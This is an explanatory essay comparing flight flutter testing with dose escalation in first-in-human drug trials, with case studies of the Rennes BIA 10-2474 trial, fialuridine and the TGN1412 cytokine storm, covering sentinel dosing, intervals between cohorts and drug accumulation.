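Two knots is much less than the gap between most test points. Kehoe warns that an aircraft may go from stable to unstable within a few knots, and that testers still have to fly close to flutter before they can detect it. If damping stays adequate until just before flutter, even perfect measurements of it give no useful warning. The flutter margin can help if converging frequencies cause the flutter, but it requires accurate measurements of the vibrations involved.

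Engineers can measure a vibration only if they can start it. In a 1950s test of a tail fin, pilots moved the rudder sharply at increasing speeds and saw nothing wrong. Small rockets then set off flutter 5 knots below a speed the aircraft had already reached. Manual control movements can excite vibrations only up to about 10 Hz, and they may be too weak even at lower frequencies.

If an aircraft flies at a given speed without flutter, that speed is not necessarily safe. The Transavia PL12/T-400, a light aircraft, passed flutter tests in 1986 that relied on control movements and ordinary turbulence to shake the aircraft. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom shook violently. The tests had covered the right speeds, but with smaller disturbances than the aircraft would meet in service. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* describes another case, in which an aircraft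 fluttered at a lower speed than it had previously flown.

Poor shaking also makes damping estimates unreliable. On the Aerostructures Test Wing, engineers got usable estimates at only 15 of 21 test points, because the bending vibration was too weak at the others. Engineers testing the B-58 bomber found they had to shake the aircraft at least three to four times as strongly as turbulence did. Weak shaking tends to make damping estimates too low, which seems cautious, but it also scatters them, which can hide a real decline.

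Suppose the true damping ratio is 0.05 at 300 knots and 0.04 at 320. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 400 knots. If the first estimate is too high by 0.005 and the second too low by the same amount, the line reaches zero at 355 knots. If the errors are reversed, both estimates are 0.045 and the line never reaches zero. More test points reduce this problem, unless they are all at speeds where the damping has not yet changed.

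### Looking for a similar sign in a drug trial

Some drugs have a measurable effect that grows before it becomes harmful. A blood thinner makes blood take longer to clot, and researchers can measure this well before anyone bleeds seriously. Other drugs slow the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, which lengthens the QT interval on an electrocardiogram and makes a dangerous rhythm more likely. In both cases, researchers can plot the measurement against exposure after each cohort and predict it for the next dose, much as engineers do with damping.

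Many drugs have no such sign. The harm may be unrelated to the intended effect, so a drug can lower blood pressure as planned while injuring the liver. It may occur in an organ that staff can't easily sample, such as the brain. If a drug acts on tumour cells, healthy volunteers may lack its target. An allergic reaction may depend on one person's immune system, in which case clean results from everyone else are weak evidence about that person's risk. Immune reactions can also amplify themselves, as activated cells release signals that activate more cells. The first clear rise in those signals may then be the beginning of the harm, leaving little or no room to raise the dose again.

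Engineers can also disturb a stable structure slightly and watch it recover. Doctors can do something similar for blood sugar by giving a volunteer a sugary drink and measuring how quickly the level returns to normal. But they have no comparable test for most of the ways a new drug might cause harm.

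## How long to wait before the next step

The wait between steps has to be longer than the time the drug takes to show its harm. If it is shorter, the number of extra people who receive the drug before the first sign is roughly

delay ÷ time between doses

Suppose a reaction takes three hours to appear. If staff dose one volunteer every hour, three more people will have had the drug by then. If they dose one every ten minutes, as in the TGN1412 trial, they have time to dose 18 more, which is more people than most cohorts include.

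When cohorts follow each other too quickly, more people receive the drug, at higher doses, before a delayed harm appears. Suppose a new cohort of six people starts each week at double the previous dose, and the harm takes four weeks to appear. By the time the first cohort falls ill, another 24 people have had the drug, and the last six received 16 times the dose that caused the illness.

### Between participants

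In sentinel dosing, one participant receives the drug first, and staff observe that person before dosing the rest of the cohort. The EMA expects this in every single-dose and multiple-dose cohort unless the researchers can justify another approach. If the trial uses a placebo, one person can receive the drug and another the placebo at the same time. Staff then review all the data on these two before dosing anyone else.

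The guideline gives no fixed interval, because the right interval depends on how the drug moves through the body, how it acts and how much the researchers know about it. It also says that sentinels may become more important later in the escalation, for instance on the steep part of the dose-response curve or after adverse events too mild to stop the trial.

A sentinel helps most when the harm is common. Suppose a dose harms half of the people who take it, the harm appears within the observation period, and the team stops dosing at the first sign of it. If six people take the dose together, three are harmed on average. If one person takes it first, as a sentinel, the average falls to 1.75, because half the time the sentinel is unaffected and the other five go ahead. Dosing all six one at a time lowers the average to about one, but requires five waits instead of one. For a harm that affects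 one person in ten, a single sentinel lowers the average only from 0.60 to 0.55.

### Between cohorts

The EMA says that the next cohort should not start until everyone in the previous one has had the treatment and the team has reviewed the results. In some cases the team may go ahead with incomplete measurements of drug levels, or without measurements of the drug's effect, but it must have the safety data first. The protocol may allow the team to extend a review if something unexpected appears, but shortening a review always requires a formal amendment.

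The EMA gives an example in which researchers decide whether to raise the dose after 48 hours, but the harm appears on day seven. A team that started a new cohort every three days would already have given two higher doses by then.

A drug's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it, is a useful first guide to how long to wait. After five half-lives, about 3% of the drug remains. That takes about two days for a drug with a half-life of 10 hours and 15 weeks for an antibody with a half-life of three weeks. Researchers don't always wait that long before dosing the next cohort, because harm that depends on the peak concentration may appear within hours. But a drug can start damage that continues after it has left the blood, so five half-lives may be too short.

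### From single to repeated doses

If a volunteer takes another dose before the last one has gone, the drug accumulates. Let τ be the time between doses and t½ the half-life. The fraction of the drug left when the next dose arrives is 2^(−τ/t½). After many equal doses, the amount in the body just after a dose, compared with the amount after the first, is

accumulation ratio = 1/(1 − 2^(−τ/t½))

For a drug taken once a day:

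| Half-life | Left after 24 hours | Accumulation ratio | Doses needed to reach 90% of the final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 19% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 24 hours | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 48 hours | 71% | 3.4 | 7 |
| 7 days | 91% | 10.6 | 24 |

A volunteer who takes 50 mg a day of a drug with a 24-hour half-life eventually has about as much in the body as right after a single 100 mg dose. The single-dose part of the trial should therefore have reached 100 mg before anyone starts on 50 mg a day. With a seven-day half-life, the same daily dose would eventually build up to the equivalent of a single 530 mg dose. A ten-day course would reach only 63% of that level, so it couldn't show whether that level is safe.

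The formula assumes a constant half-life. If the body's means of removing the drug begin to saturate, the half-life grows with the dose, and a ratio calculated from low doses will be too low for higher ones.

A drug's effect can accumulate even if the blood is clear of the drug before each new dose. If each daily dose permanently disables half of the enzyme molecules that are still working, and the body replaces them very slowly, only about 3% of the enzyme still works after five doses. EMA therefore recommends that researchers consider monitoring volunteers until the enzyme's activity has returned to normal or to an acceptable level.

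### The Rennes trial

The drug BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a signalling molecule that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. The Portuguese company Bial developed it mainly to treat nerve pain and hired the research company Biotrial to run the first-in-human trial in Rennes, France.

The single-dose part began in July 2015. It had eight cohorts, each with six people on the drug and two on placebo, and doses ranged from 0.25 to 100 mg. In the first cohort, one person on the drug and one on placebo took their dose 24 hours before the others. In each later cohort, all eight people took their dose at the same time, according to *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), the report of two inspectors whom the French health minister asked to investigate. Nobody was seriously harmed at any dose.

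In the next part, volunteers were to take one dose a day for ten days. These cohorts had no sentinels.

| Daily dose | Dates | Total for each person on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 6–15 October 2015 | 25 mg |
| 5 mg | 28 October–6 November | 50 mg |
| 10 mg | 17–26 November | 100 mg |
| 20 mg | 9–18 December | 200 mg |
| 50 mg | from 6 January 2016 | 250–300 mg before the trial stopped |

A sixth cohort was due to take 100 mg a day.

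On Sunday 10 January, the day of his fifth dose, one volunteer in the 50 mg cohort became ill and went to hospital that evening. At eight the next morning, staff gave the other seven volunteers their sixth dose. Five received the drug and two received the placebo. By then the sick man had been in hospital for more than ten hours, but d'Autume and Duhamel found that Biotrial had not asked how he was. If it had, it would have learned that he had got worse in the early morning. Bial and Biotrial suspended the trial that afternoon.

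The man was brain-dead three days after his symptoms began, and died. The other five people on the drug were in hospital by 15 January. Two got worse for three or four days before they improved, and still had problems with coordination and memory when they left. Two had milder symptoms and recovered without apparent lasting damage, and one had no symptoms. Scans of four of the six, including the man who died, showed damage on both sides of the brain, in the hippocampus (which is important for memory) and part of the brainstem.

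The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written by experts appointed by ANSM, the French medicines regulator, attributes the volunteers' symptoms to the build-up of BIA 10-2474 over several days. Ninety people had taken the drug, but the symptoms occurred in only one cohort. The experts thought it very unlikely that all the affected volunteers shared a rare genetic trait, an infection or a reaction to something they had eaten.

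The drug was also much more potent in people than the animal studies had suggested. Researchers could have predicted from monkeys that 10 to 40 mg would block FAAH completely, but in the volunteers 5 mg blocked it almost completely. So at 50 mg, most of the drug could not block any more FAAH, but it could bind to other proteins. In laboratory tests, BIA 10-2474 blocked some other enzymes at concentrations only 50 to 100 times those needed to block FAAH. For a similar drug from Pfizer, the ratio was about 14,000.

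The drug also stayed in the body longer than expected. After single doses of 100 mg, its average half-life was about 10 hours, so little of it should have built up from day to day. But in the 50 mg cohort, its concentration in the blood just before each dose was still rising slightly on the fifth and sixth days. With a constant 10-hour half-life, it would have stopped rising noticeably by the third day.

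The experts suspected a larger build-up in the brain. If the drug's half-life there were 48 hours (an invented figure), five daily doses of 50 mg would leave as much in the brain as a single dose of 140 mg. This would explain why 50 mg a day did harm when a single dose of 100 mg did not. The total amount taken is a less convincing explanation, because the 20 mg cohort took 200 mg over ten days without serious harm, not much less than the 250 mg taken before the first illness.

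In 2016 the experts could not say which protein BIA 10-2474 had damaged, or whether it had done so by blocking an enzyme. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that after nearly 18 months of investigation, US and European regulators both confirmed the general explanation, attributing the harm to the drug's effects outside its intended target, FAAH. Hundreds of people have taken other FAAH blockers without similar harm.

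The animal studies gave little warning. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* notes that animals showed weakness and poor coordination, even at doses below those regarded as toxic. ANSM's experts also found brain damage in a few rodents at very high doses, but concluded that nothing in the file should have ruled out a human trial. Two volunteers on 10 mg a day had brief episodes of blurred vision, which the trial team dismissed, partly because nobody on higher doses had them.

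#### What a different wait could have changed

The 50 mg cohort started 19 days after the 20 mg cohort finished, so the team had waited long enough to see whether those volunteers became ill. But it did not yet have the analysis of their blood samples, so it chose the new dose using drug levels from the 10 mg cohort. From 20 mg a day, exposure was rising faster than dose. The missing results were therefore the ones most likely to have shown this before the team raised the dose 2.5-fold. The experts recommend scheduling cohorts so that researchers can use blood results from the dose immediately below.

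Giving one person the drug before the others, as a sentinel, would have helped only if the lead had been long enough. With a one-day lead, as in the first single-dose cohort, the others on the drug would have taken four doses by the time the sentinel fell ill. With a ten-day lead, the length of a full course, they would have taken none. Five of the six people on the drug had symptoms, so a sentinel chosen at random would probably have given a warning.

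d'Autume and Duhamel found that the trial plan did not break the rules of the time, but did not protect the volunteers well enough. They considered both companies insufficiently cautious in choosing the 50 mg dose, and identified three major failings after the first man fell ill. Biotrial continued dosing without finding out how he was. It did not tell the other volunteers about his condition or ask whether they still agreed to take part. The companies also did not inform the regulator until Thursday 14 January.

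The two reports differ on whether Biotrial thought that weekend that the man's illness could be linked to the drug. ANSM's experts infer from the Monday doses that it did not, while the inspectors say it had acknowledged a possible link when he went to hospital. If the inspectors are right, the decision to give those doses is much harder to defend. Stopping on Monday morning might not have prevented the other volunteers' illness, because they had already taken five doses, but it would have spared them a sixth. CenterWatch's *Biotrial contests Marisol Touraine’s statement, disagrees with IGAS* reports that Biotrial disagreed with the inspectors' findings and said it had put the regulators' recommendations into effect immediately after the accident.

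### Harm after weeks or months

In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave fialuridine, an experimental antiviral drug, to 15 people with chronic hepatitis B. They had not learned of the drug's main danger from earlier courses of up to four weeks, and the new course was to last 24 weeks. In the thirteenth week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but the damage continued. Seven patients became severely ill. Five of them died, and the other two survived with liver transplants.

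Fialuridine damages mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, by getting into their DNA. A cell can work for weeks while its mitochondria deteriorate, so waiting an extra week between doses or cohorts would have made little difference. Early signs were also harder to interpret because hepatitis itself causes abnormal liver tests.

The researchers had increased the length of treatment sixfold in one step. They could have increased it in stages, with courses of 8 and 16 weeks before one of 24. The 16-week course would still have harmed a few patients, because the harm took about that long to appear.

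They could also have spaced out the starting dates. If one patient had started each week, 14 would have been on the drug by week 13. With one start every four weeks, four would have been on it, the last for only a week, but it would have taken 56 weeks for all 15 patients to start.

The wait is even harder to set for engineered immune cells, because they can multiply after the infusion and remain in the body for years, so they have no fixed half-life from which to calculate it. EMA's guideline does not formally cover these treatments, although EMA says some of its principles may apply. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration required warnings about later cancers on a group of approved engineered-cell treatments for blood cancer, and advised doctors to monitor patients for life. A trial can't wait that long between cohorts, so researchers have to treat the next cohort before some of the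 possible harms have had time to appear.

### Delay in flight

Most air loads take effect immediately. When a pilot pulls into a turn, the wing bends within a fraction of a second and engineers can see the strain on their screens. Heating takes longer. If a panel closes half of the remaining gap to its final temperature every minute, a pilot who holds the speed for one minute has tested only half of the temperature rise, while five minutes covers 97% of it. Time at speed is therefore a separate quantity for testers to increase. The same mathematics applies to a drug that accumulates towards a steady level.

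The X-15A-2 was a rocket aircraft with a coating that charred and wore away to protect it from heat. On 3 October 1967, William Knight flew it to Mach 6.7, up from Mach 4.94 on its previous flight. Shock waves from a dummy engine beneath the tail concentrated heat on the fin that held the engine. The heat burned holes in the fin, and the dummy engine fell off before landing. Knight landed safely, but the aircraft never flew again.

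Engineers could assess the damage properly only once the aircraft had landed, long after the test point was over. Waiting between flights would have let them find such damage before flying faster, but could not have protected the flight on which it happened. To protect that flight, they would have needed either temperature sensors in the right part of the fin or a smaller increase in speed.

Metal fatigue can take years to appear. Each flight may lengthen a crack slightly, so even a long series of normal flights may end in a sudden failure. Two de Havilland Comets, from the first generation of jet airliners, broke up in 1954 after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Investigators then put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its internal pressure until it burst. Manufacturers now simulate flights on an airframe on the ground, much faster than airlines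 fly real ones, so that cracks are likely to appear in the tests first. A drug trial can't speed up a human body in this way, although long animal studies serve a similar purpose.

Slow analysis can cause the same problem even when the damage is immediate. Engineers can watch some measurements during a test flight, but may need hours or days to process the rest. If the next flight takes off before they finish, its planners are relying on older data, much as the trial's investigators were when they dosed the 50 mg cohort in Rennes.

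### What waiting costs

Waiting longer has a smaller downside than adding cohorts because it usually exposes nobody else to the drug. At Rennes, giving a sentinel a ten-day lead in all six repeated-dose cohorts would have added 60 days. The first five cohorts had taken three months to get under way.

Waiting may harm patients more than it harms the company. Someone with advanced cancer may not have 60 days to wait for a place in a trial. Long pauses can also end research. After the death in Rennes, regulators and companies halted trials of other FAAH blockers because nobody knew whether the whole class was dangerous. One of these trials, described in *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279*, tested a treatment for social anxiety and was paused from January to December 2016. *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology*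 reports that researchers never completed many of the paused trials.

The danger turned out to be specific to one drug, but the pause was reasonable when regulators ordered it. Later trials of these drugs in psychiatric conditions had mixed results, according to the same review, so it is unclear how much benefit patients lost.

### When nobody knows the delay

Waiting slightly longer may be useless if researchers don't know how long a harm takes to appear. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a dose is harmful. If it is, there is a 75% chance that the harm is fast, in which case the chance that it has yet to appear halves every two days, and a 25% chance that it appears only after ten weeks. If a sentinel remains well for a week, the chance that the dose is harmful falls from 20% to 7%. It is 6% after two weeks and still 6% after four. The second two weeks add almost nothing because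 the first two have already ruled out nearly all the fast harm, and slow harm would not have appeared yet.

The researchers have to choose between waiting ten weeks and limiting the harm if they continue sooner and are wrong. They can keep few people on the drug at once and keep one small group several weeks ahead of the rest. They can also look for an earlier sign of slow damage, such as a change in how mitochondria work, instead of waiting for an organ to fail. None of this helps unless they keep in touch with earlier participants, so the EMA wants the protocol to specify how long staff will follow each person, including for delayed reactions.

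Knowing how a drug works can narrow the estimate of how long its harms might take to appear. If it blocks an enzyme for three days, its effect can build up with daily doses. If it harms the cells that make red blood cells, anaemia may take weeks to develop, because existing red cells live for about four months. Harm from a drug that gets into DNA may take even longer to appear. If the mechanism suggests a delay of months, seeing no harm after 48 hours is a poor reason to raise the dose.

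## The TGN1412 trial of 2006

In March 2006, six healthy men in London became critically ill after receiving the first human dose of the antibody TGN1412. The dose was 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated. The plan included three higher doses, but the first was already enough for the drug to occupy about 90% of its target.

### What the antibody was for

A T cell normally needs two signals before it becomes active. One comes through its T-cell receptor, which fits only a particular piece of a virus or other pathogen, so an infection activates only the few T cells with a matching receptor. The other comes through CD28, another protein on the cell's surface. Most antibodies that activate CD28 can supply the second signal, but the T cell still needs the first. TGN1412 was a superagonist, a rarer kind of antibody that attaches to a different part of CD28 and can activate T cells without a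 signal through the receptor. It could therefore activate a large share of the body's T cells at once.

The German company TeGenero hoped to use TGN1412 against a type of leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints. A drug that activates T cells might treat arthritis because, in rodents, similar antibodies had mainly stimulated regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system. In the Royal Statistical Society's report on the trial, the immunologist Peter Lachmann calls this selectivity surprising, because nearly all helper T cells and about half of killer T cells carry CD28.

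Researchers in Würzburg, who had developed the antibodies, proposed an explanation in which the antibody first activates ordinary T cells, which release a growth signal. Regulatory T cells respond strongly to this signal, multiply and suppress the ordinary ones. Gogishvili, Langenhorst and colleagues (2009) tested this idea in *Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice*, using an antibody against mouse CD28. Cytokines (immune signalling proteins) stayed at harmless levels. When the researchers removed the regulatory T cells beforehand, the same antibody triggered the release of inflammatory cytokines throughout the body.

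The treatment therefore starts one immune reaction and relies on a second to contain it. Lachmann thought this explanation should have been a reason for some caution, since the balance between the two reactions might differ between species and even between people.

### 13 March 2006

TeGenero hired the contract research company Parexel, which ran the trial in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital. Six men aged 19 to 34 received 0.1 mg of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight, and two received a placebo. Each infusion lasted three to six minutes, and staff began a new one every ten minutes:

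| Time | Infusion |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | TGN1412, 8.4 mg |
| 08:10 | Placebo |
| 08:20 | TGN1412, 6.8 mg |
| 08:30 | TGN1412, 8.8 mg |
| 08:40 | TGN1412, 8.2 mg |
| 08:50 | TGN1412, 7.2 mg |
| 09:00 | TGN1412, 8.2 mg |
| 09:10 | Placebo |

Five of the six men developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusion. All six had lower back pain, which began after 57 to 95 minutes. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, the hospital doctors who later treated the men, reported these symptoms in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006).

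On these timings, the first man could not have given a warning before about 08:50. By then, four men had received the drug and one the placebo, and the fifth dose of the drug was due to start. If the first man's headache began after 60 minutes, the median, it coincided with the start of the last dose of the drug. The ten-minute gaps could have revealed only a reaction that began almost at once. The volunteers' information sheet attributed the staggering to "practical reasons".

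The men became restless and had nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea. Their blood pressure fell three and a half to about four and a half hours after the infusion, and their temperatures rose to about 40°C. Staff gave the first steroids, which suppress immune reactions, after about five and a half hours. One man seemed to recover, then got worse, and needed a ventilator 12 hours after his dose. Fearing that the others would follow the same course, doctors moved them all to intensive care at about 16 hours. All six had damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting.

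TeGenero had relied on close monitoring of cytokines to keep the volunteers safe. The level of tumour necrosis factor, an inflammatory cytokine, had risen from about 3 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre of blood in the first hour, and to nearly 4,700 after four hours. A quick test could have given a clear warning at about the same time as the headaches. But an outside laboratory analysed the blood samples that the protocol required at eight hours, so the doctors did not have those results while deciding what to do. The Royal Statistical Society believes that cytokine results may not have been available that day either.

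All six men survived. Four spent four to seven days in intensive care, and the two most seriously ill spent 11 and 21 days there. Over the first month, all six had peeling skin and muscle weakness, and five had headaches and difficulty concentrating or finding words. Tissue died in the fingers and toes of the first man to need a ventilator. The National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, the UK laboratory that tested the remaining drug, says on its page about the trial that one volunteer lost fingers and toes and that all six learned they might have health problems later.

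### Two calculations of the first dose

Jennifer Sims, of the drug company AstraZeneca, was a member of an industry task force on early trials. Her *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose* compares two ways to choose a starting dose for TGN1412.

The first calculation begins with the monkeys' no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) of 50 mg/kg. Scaling by body surface area gives a human equivalent dose of about 16 mg/kg, and the usual safety factor of 10 lowers this to 1.6 mg/kg. By this method, TeGenero's dose of 0.1 mg/kg was unusually cautious, since it was 16 times lower than the calculated dose and 500 times lower than the dose the monkeys had received.

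The margin disappears if it is measured against any effect rather than against harm. Breckenridge (2006), in *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines*, gives 0.3 mg/kg as the highest dose that had no effect in monkeys. Scaled by surface area in the same way, that is about 0.1 mg/kg in humans. So even if people had responded exactly as monkeys did, the first dose was about the highest at which TGN1412 would be expected to have no effect, which left no safety factor.

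The second calculation uses binding. A 70 kg man receives 7 mg. In 2.5 litres of blood plasma, this makes 2.8 mg per litre, and because the antibody has a molecular weight of 150,000, the concentration is 18.7 nanomoles per litre (nM). Sims gives a Kd (the concentration for 50% occupancy) of 1.88 nM, so the occupancy is

18.7/(18.7 + 1.88) = 91%

Sims gets an occupancy of 90%, because she allows for the small amount of drug that has left the plasma by binding to cells. For an occupancy of 10%, the concentration has to be a ninth of Kd, or 0.21 nM. That takes 0.08 mg of the drug, about 0.001 mg/kg.

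A test on human T cells also suggests a much lower starting dose. The mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived made the cells multiply at a concentration of 0.1 mg per litre. Reaching that concentration in 2.5 litres of plasma takes 0.25 mg, or about 0.003 mg/kg, although Sims warns that TGN1412 may have been more or less potent than the mouse antibody. Breckenridge puts the MABEL at 0.005 mg/kg. These estimates differ by up to a factor of five, but even the highest is 20 times lower than the dose the men received.

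The trial was to have four cohorts of eight people. The same formula gives the occupancy for each planned dose:

| Dose | Concentration just after infusion | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mg/kg | 19 nM | 90.9% |
| 0.5 mg/kg | 93 nM | 98.0% |
| 2 mg/kg | 373 nM | 99.5% |
| 5 mg/kg | 933 nM | 99.8% |

The first dose raised the volunteers' receptor occupancy from 0 to 91%. The remaining steps would have raised the dose 50-fold but occupancy by only nine percentage points. For this receptor, nearly all of the escalation happened in the first infusion, although the fivefold increase to 0.5 mg/kg might have looked like the dangerous step in the plan.

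With steps of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% occupancy, the doses would have been about 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09 mg/kg. Even the fifth cohort would have received slightly less than the men at Northwick Park.

These figures apply to receptors in the blood just after an infusion. Most T cells are in tissues such as the lymph nodes, where the concentration of the drug may be lower. Occupancy is also an imperfect guide to the effect of a drug that activates its receptor, so starting at 10% occupancy might still have caused harm. Neither problem justifies starting at 91%, and both are reasons to start lower than 0.001 mg/kg or to test the cells' response more thoroughly.

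### Why the monkeys were a poor guide

TeGenero had good reason to choose monkeys, because the outer part of CD28, where the antibody binds, seemed to be identical in monkeys and people. After the trial, some scientists suspected a difference of up to 4%, but *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that later work disproved this. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that in 25 monkeys from two species, the outer part of the protein matched the human version completely, and that TGN1412 bound similarly to monkey and human T cells. But the monkey cells did not show the rise in calcium that normally follows T cell activation.

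Better measurements of binding would not have exposed the problem. Lachmann criticised the lack of data on how strongly the antibody bound in each species, but he doubted that correcting for differences in binding could explain why men reacted to 0.1 mg/kg when monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg.

Most reviews now give an explanation from 2010 that concerns effector memory T cells. These cells remain in the tissues after an infection and quickly release inflammatory cytokines when reactivated. In humans, many of them carry CD28, so TGN1412 could activate them. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, the corresponding helper cells in the monkeys do not carry CD28, which nobody knew in 2006.

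The target was the same in both species, but the monkey cells that mattered most lacked it, so no dose could have made those cells react to the antibody. The monkeys did tolerate 50 mg/kg, but that was no evidence about this danger, and setting the human dose 500 times lower gave no assurance against it.

The monkeys responded to the drug in other ways, which probably made them seem a better model than they were. Their T cells temporarily increased, whereas the volunteers' lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, fell by 97% within eight hours. Two cytokines also rose in the monkeys, about 9-fold at 5 mg/kg and 18-fold at 50 mg/kg. But tumour necrosis factor and interferon gamma, which rose first in the men, did not increase in the monkeys, and the animals showed no signs of illness. The researchers did not consider the changes in the monkeys very important.

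Rodents were also misleading because, as an experiment by Gogishvili and colleagues suggests, the animals' regulatory T cells could contain the reaction before it spread. The drug had shown both the benefit TeGenero wanted and the safety it needed in animals, but both depended on regulatory T cells keeping the reaction in check, which did not happen in the six young men.

### Why the cell tests missed it

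Tests on human cells can avoid the problem of differences between species, but the first ones also failed to reveal the danger. After the trial, scientists at NIBSC, who already knew what had happened to the volunteers, added TGN1412 to human blood. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007), the drug neither triggered a cytokine storm nor made the lymphocytes multiply.

By November 2006, researchers had reproduced the effect by fixing the antibody to a surface instead of letting it float freely. An antibody has two arms, which bind its target, and a tail, which receptors on other cells can bind. In a lymph node, a neighbouring cell can hold the tail while the arms hold CD28, and this may draw the CD28 molecules together and strengthen the signal. A solid surface can do the same in the laboratory. *Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review of how engineers modify antibody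 tails, argues that researchers have underestimated the role of these receptors in the trial.

The source of the cells matters too. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist* explains that T cells respond to TGN1412 only if contact with other cells has recently primed them. This happens constantly in tissues, but T cells circulating in the blood have lost the priming. Blood is the easiest human tissue to collect, so a standard test used these unresponsive T cells, which could not reveal the danger. Researchers later restored the response by keeping blood cells packed closely together for a while before adding the antibody.

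Working all this out took six years, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, a review of how such drugs have changed clinical development. A starting dose based on a cell test is only as reliable as the test. If TeGenero had relied on freely floating antibody and fresh blood cells, it might have concluded that TGN1412 had no minimum effective dose in the range tested, and started the trial at an even higher dose.

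### Was the reaction foreseeable?

In its final findings of 25 May 2006, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) attributed the volunteers' reactions to an unexpected biological effect of TGN1412, according to Pincock's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*. The agency found no errors in how the manufacturer had made the drug or how staff had diluted and given it. BioWorld reports that the agency found some departures from good clinical practice but did not consider them the cause. LabOnline's *Tightening regulations for clinical trials* reports that British and German regulators found no deficiencies in TeGenero's laboratory and animal tests and considered the reactions "completely unforeseeable".

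The Royal Statistical Society reviewed the trial's documents and found that people had foreseen this kind of reaction. In its summary of the drug, TeGenero mentioned a possible cytokine storm, because OKT3, an earlier antibody that activated T cells, had caused one. The company called for "appropriate counter-measures" without specifying them. In a letter to the ethics committee on TeGenero's notepaper, an immunologist wrote that the risk was low but could not be completely excluded.

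Neither the MHRA's medical assessor nor the committee asked why staff would dose eight people within two hours, or how they would treat a cytokine storm. The assessor described the balance of benefit and risk as favourable, although healthy volunteers could not benefit medically. The committee did ask for a simpler information sheet, and the final version no longer mentioned cytokine release.

In a report in November 2005, four months before the trial, the UK's Academy of Medical Sciences had also warned more generally that most antibodies are so specific to their human targets that they have little effect in the animals used for safety tests. Several MHRA staff had contributed to the report in a personal capacity.

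The MHRA defended dosing everyone within two hours. According to BioEdge's *Drug was culprit, not trial design, says report*, the agency said this had seemed reasonable because the human dose was such a tiny fraction of the animal dose. But that margin was only as reliable as monkeys were at predicting the human response, and staggering the doses is useful because such a margin may be wrong.

The Royal Statistical Society gives an example in which a researcher is 99% sure that a drug harms one person in 1,000, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it harms 80% of people. The chance that the first volunteer reacts is only about 0.9%. If that volunteer does react, the drug is probably the dangerous kind, and the chance that the next volunteer reacts rises to about 71%.

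If researchers ran 1,000 trials like this, with six people on the drug in each, dosing everyone together would harm about 54 people on average. Dosing one person at a time and stopping at the first reaction would harm about 16. But if the researchers knew for certain that the risk was 0.9% for everybody, waiting between doses would lower the number only from 54 to 53. Waiting therefore helps mainly when researchers are uncertain about the drug, so a low estimated risk is a poor reason to skip the wait when the drug is the first of its kind.

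A better defence of the regulator is that the trial's design was ordinary for its time. The Royal Statistical Society used a freedom of information request to obtain the designs of other first-in-human trials that the MHRA had approved. In those that compared a drug with a placebo or control in healthy volunteers, the first cohort typically had eight people, six of whom received the drug, as at Northwick Park. The TGN1412 protocol also seemed to meet the standards in the regulators' model applications, which did not specify an interval between volunteers.

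Sir Colin Dollery, co-chairman of the industry task force, thought the existing guidance covered every major safety issue. In PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*, he points to tens of thousands of trials without a major incident. But those were mainly trials of conventional chemical drugs. Between May 2004 and October 2006, the MHRA approved only 17 first-in-human trials of biological drugs in healthy volunteers, and one of them was the TGN1412 trial. That is a major-incident rate of 6%, but with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 29%, a range too wide to show whether biological drugs were dangerous or safe.

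The MHRA was probably right that the available tests could not have predicted that this dose would put all six people who received it in intensive care. Blood tests run after the trial also failed to show the danger, which is strong evidence for that view. But TeGenero had stated in writing that a cytokine storm was possible, and that was reason enough to wait a few hours after dosing the first volunteer.

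### What changed after the trial

From 1 May 2006, the MHRA needed extra expert advice before it would approve a first-in-human trial of any antibody, or of any other drug that acted on the immune system in a new way. It found six such trials that had not yet started, and their sponsors agreed to suspend them. TeGenero filed for insolvency in July.

The government also appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, who chaired the UK's Commission on Human Medicines. Its final report, published on 7 December 2006, made 22 recommendations. They included a broader approach to calculating doses, outside expert advice on higher-risk drugs, and careful thought about whether healthy volunteers are suitable, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. The group also wanted researchers to dose participants one after another. For trials like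 the one at Northwick Park, it recommended a sentinel, a participant who receives the drug before the others, as Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports.

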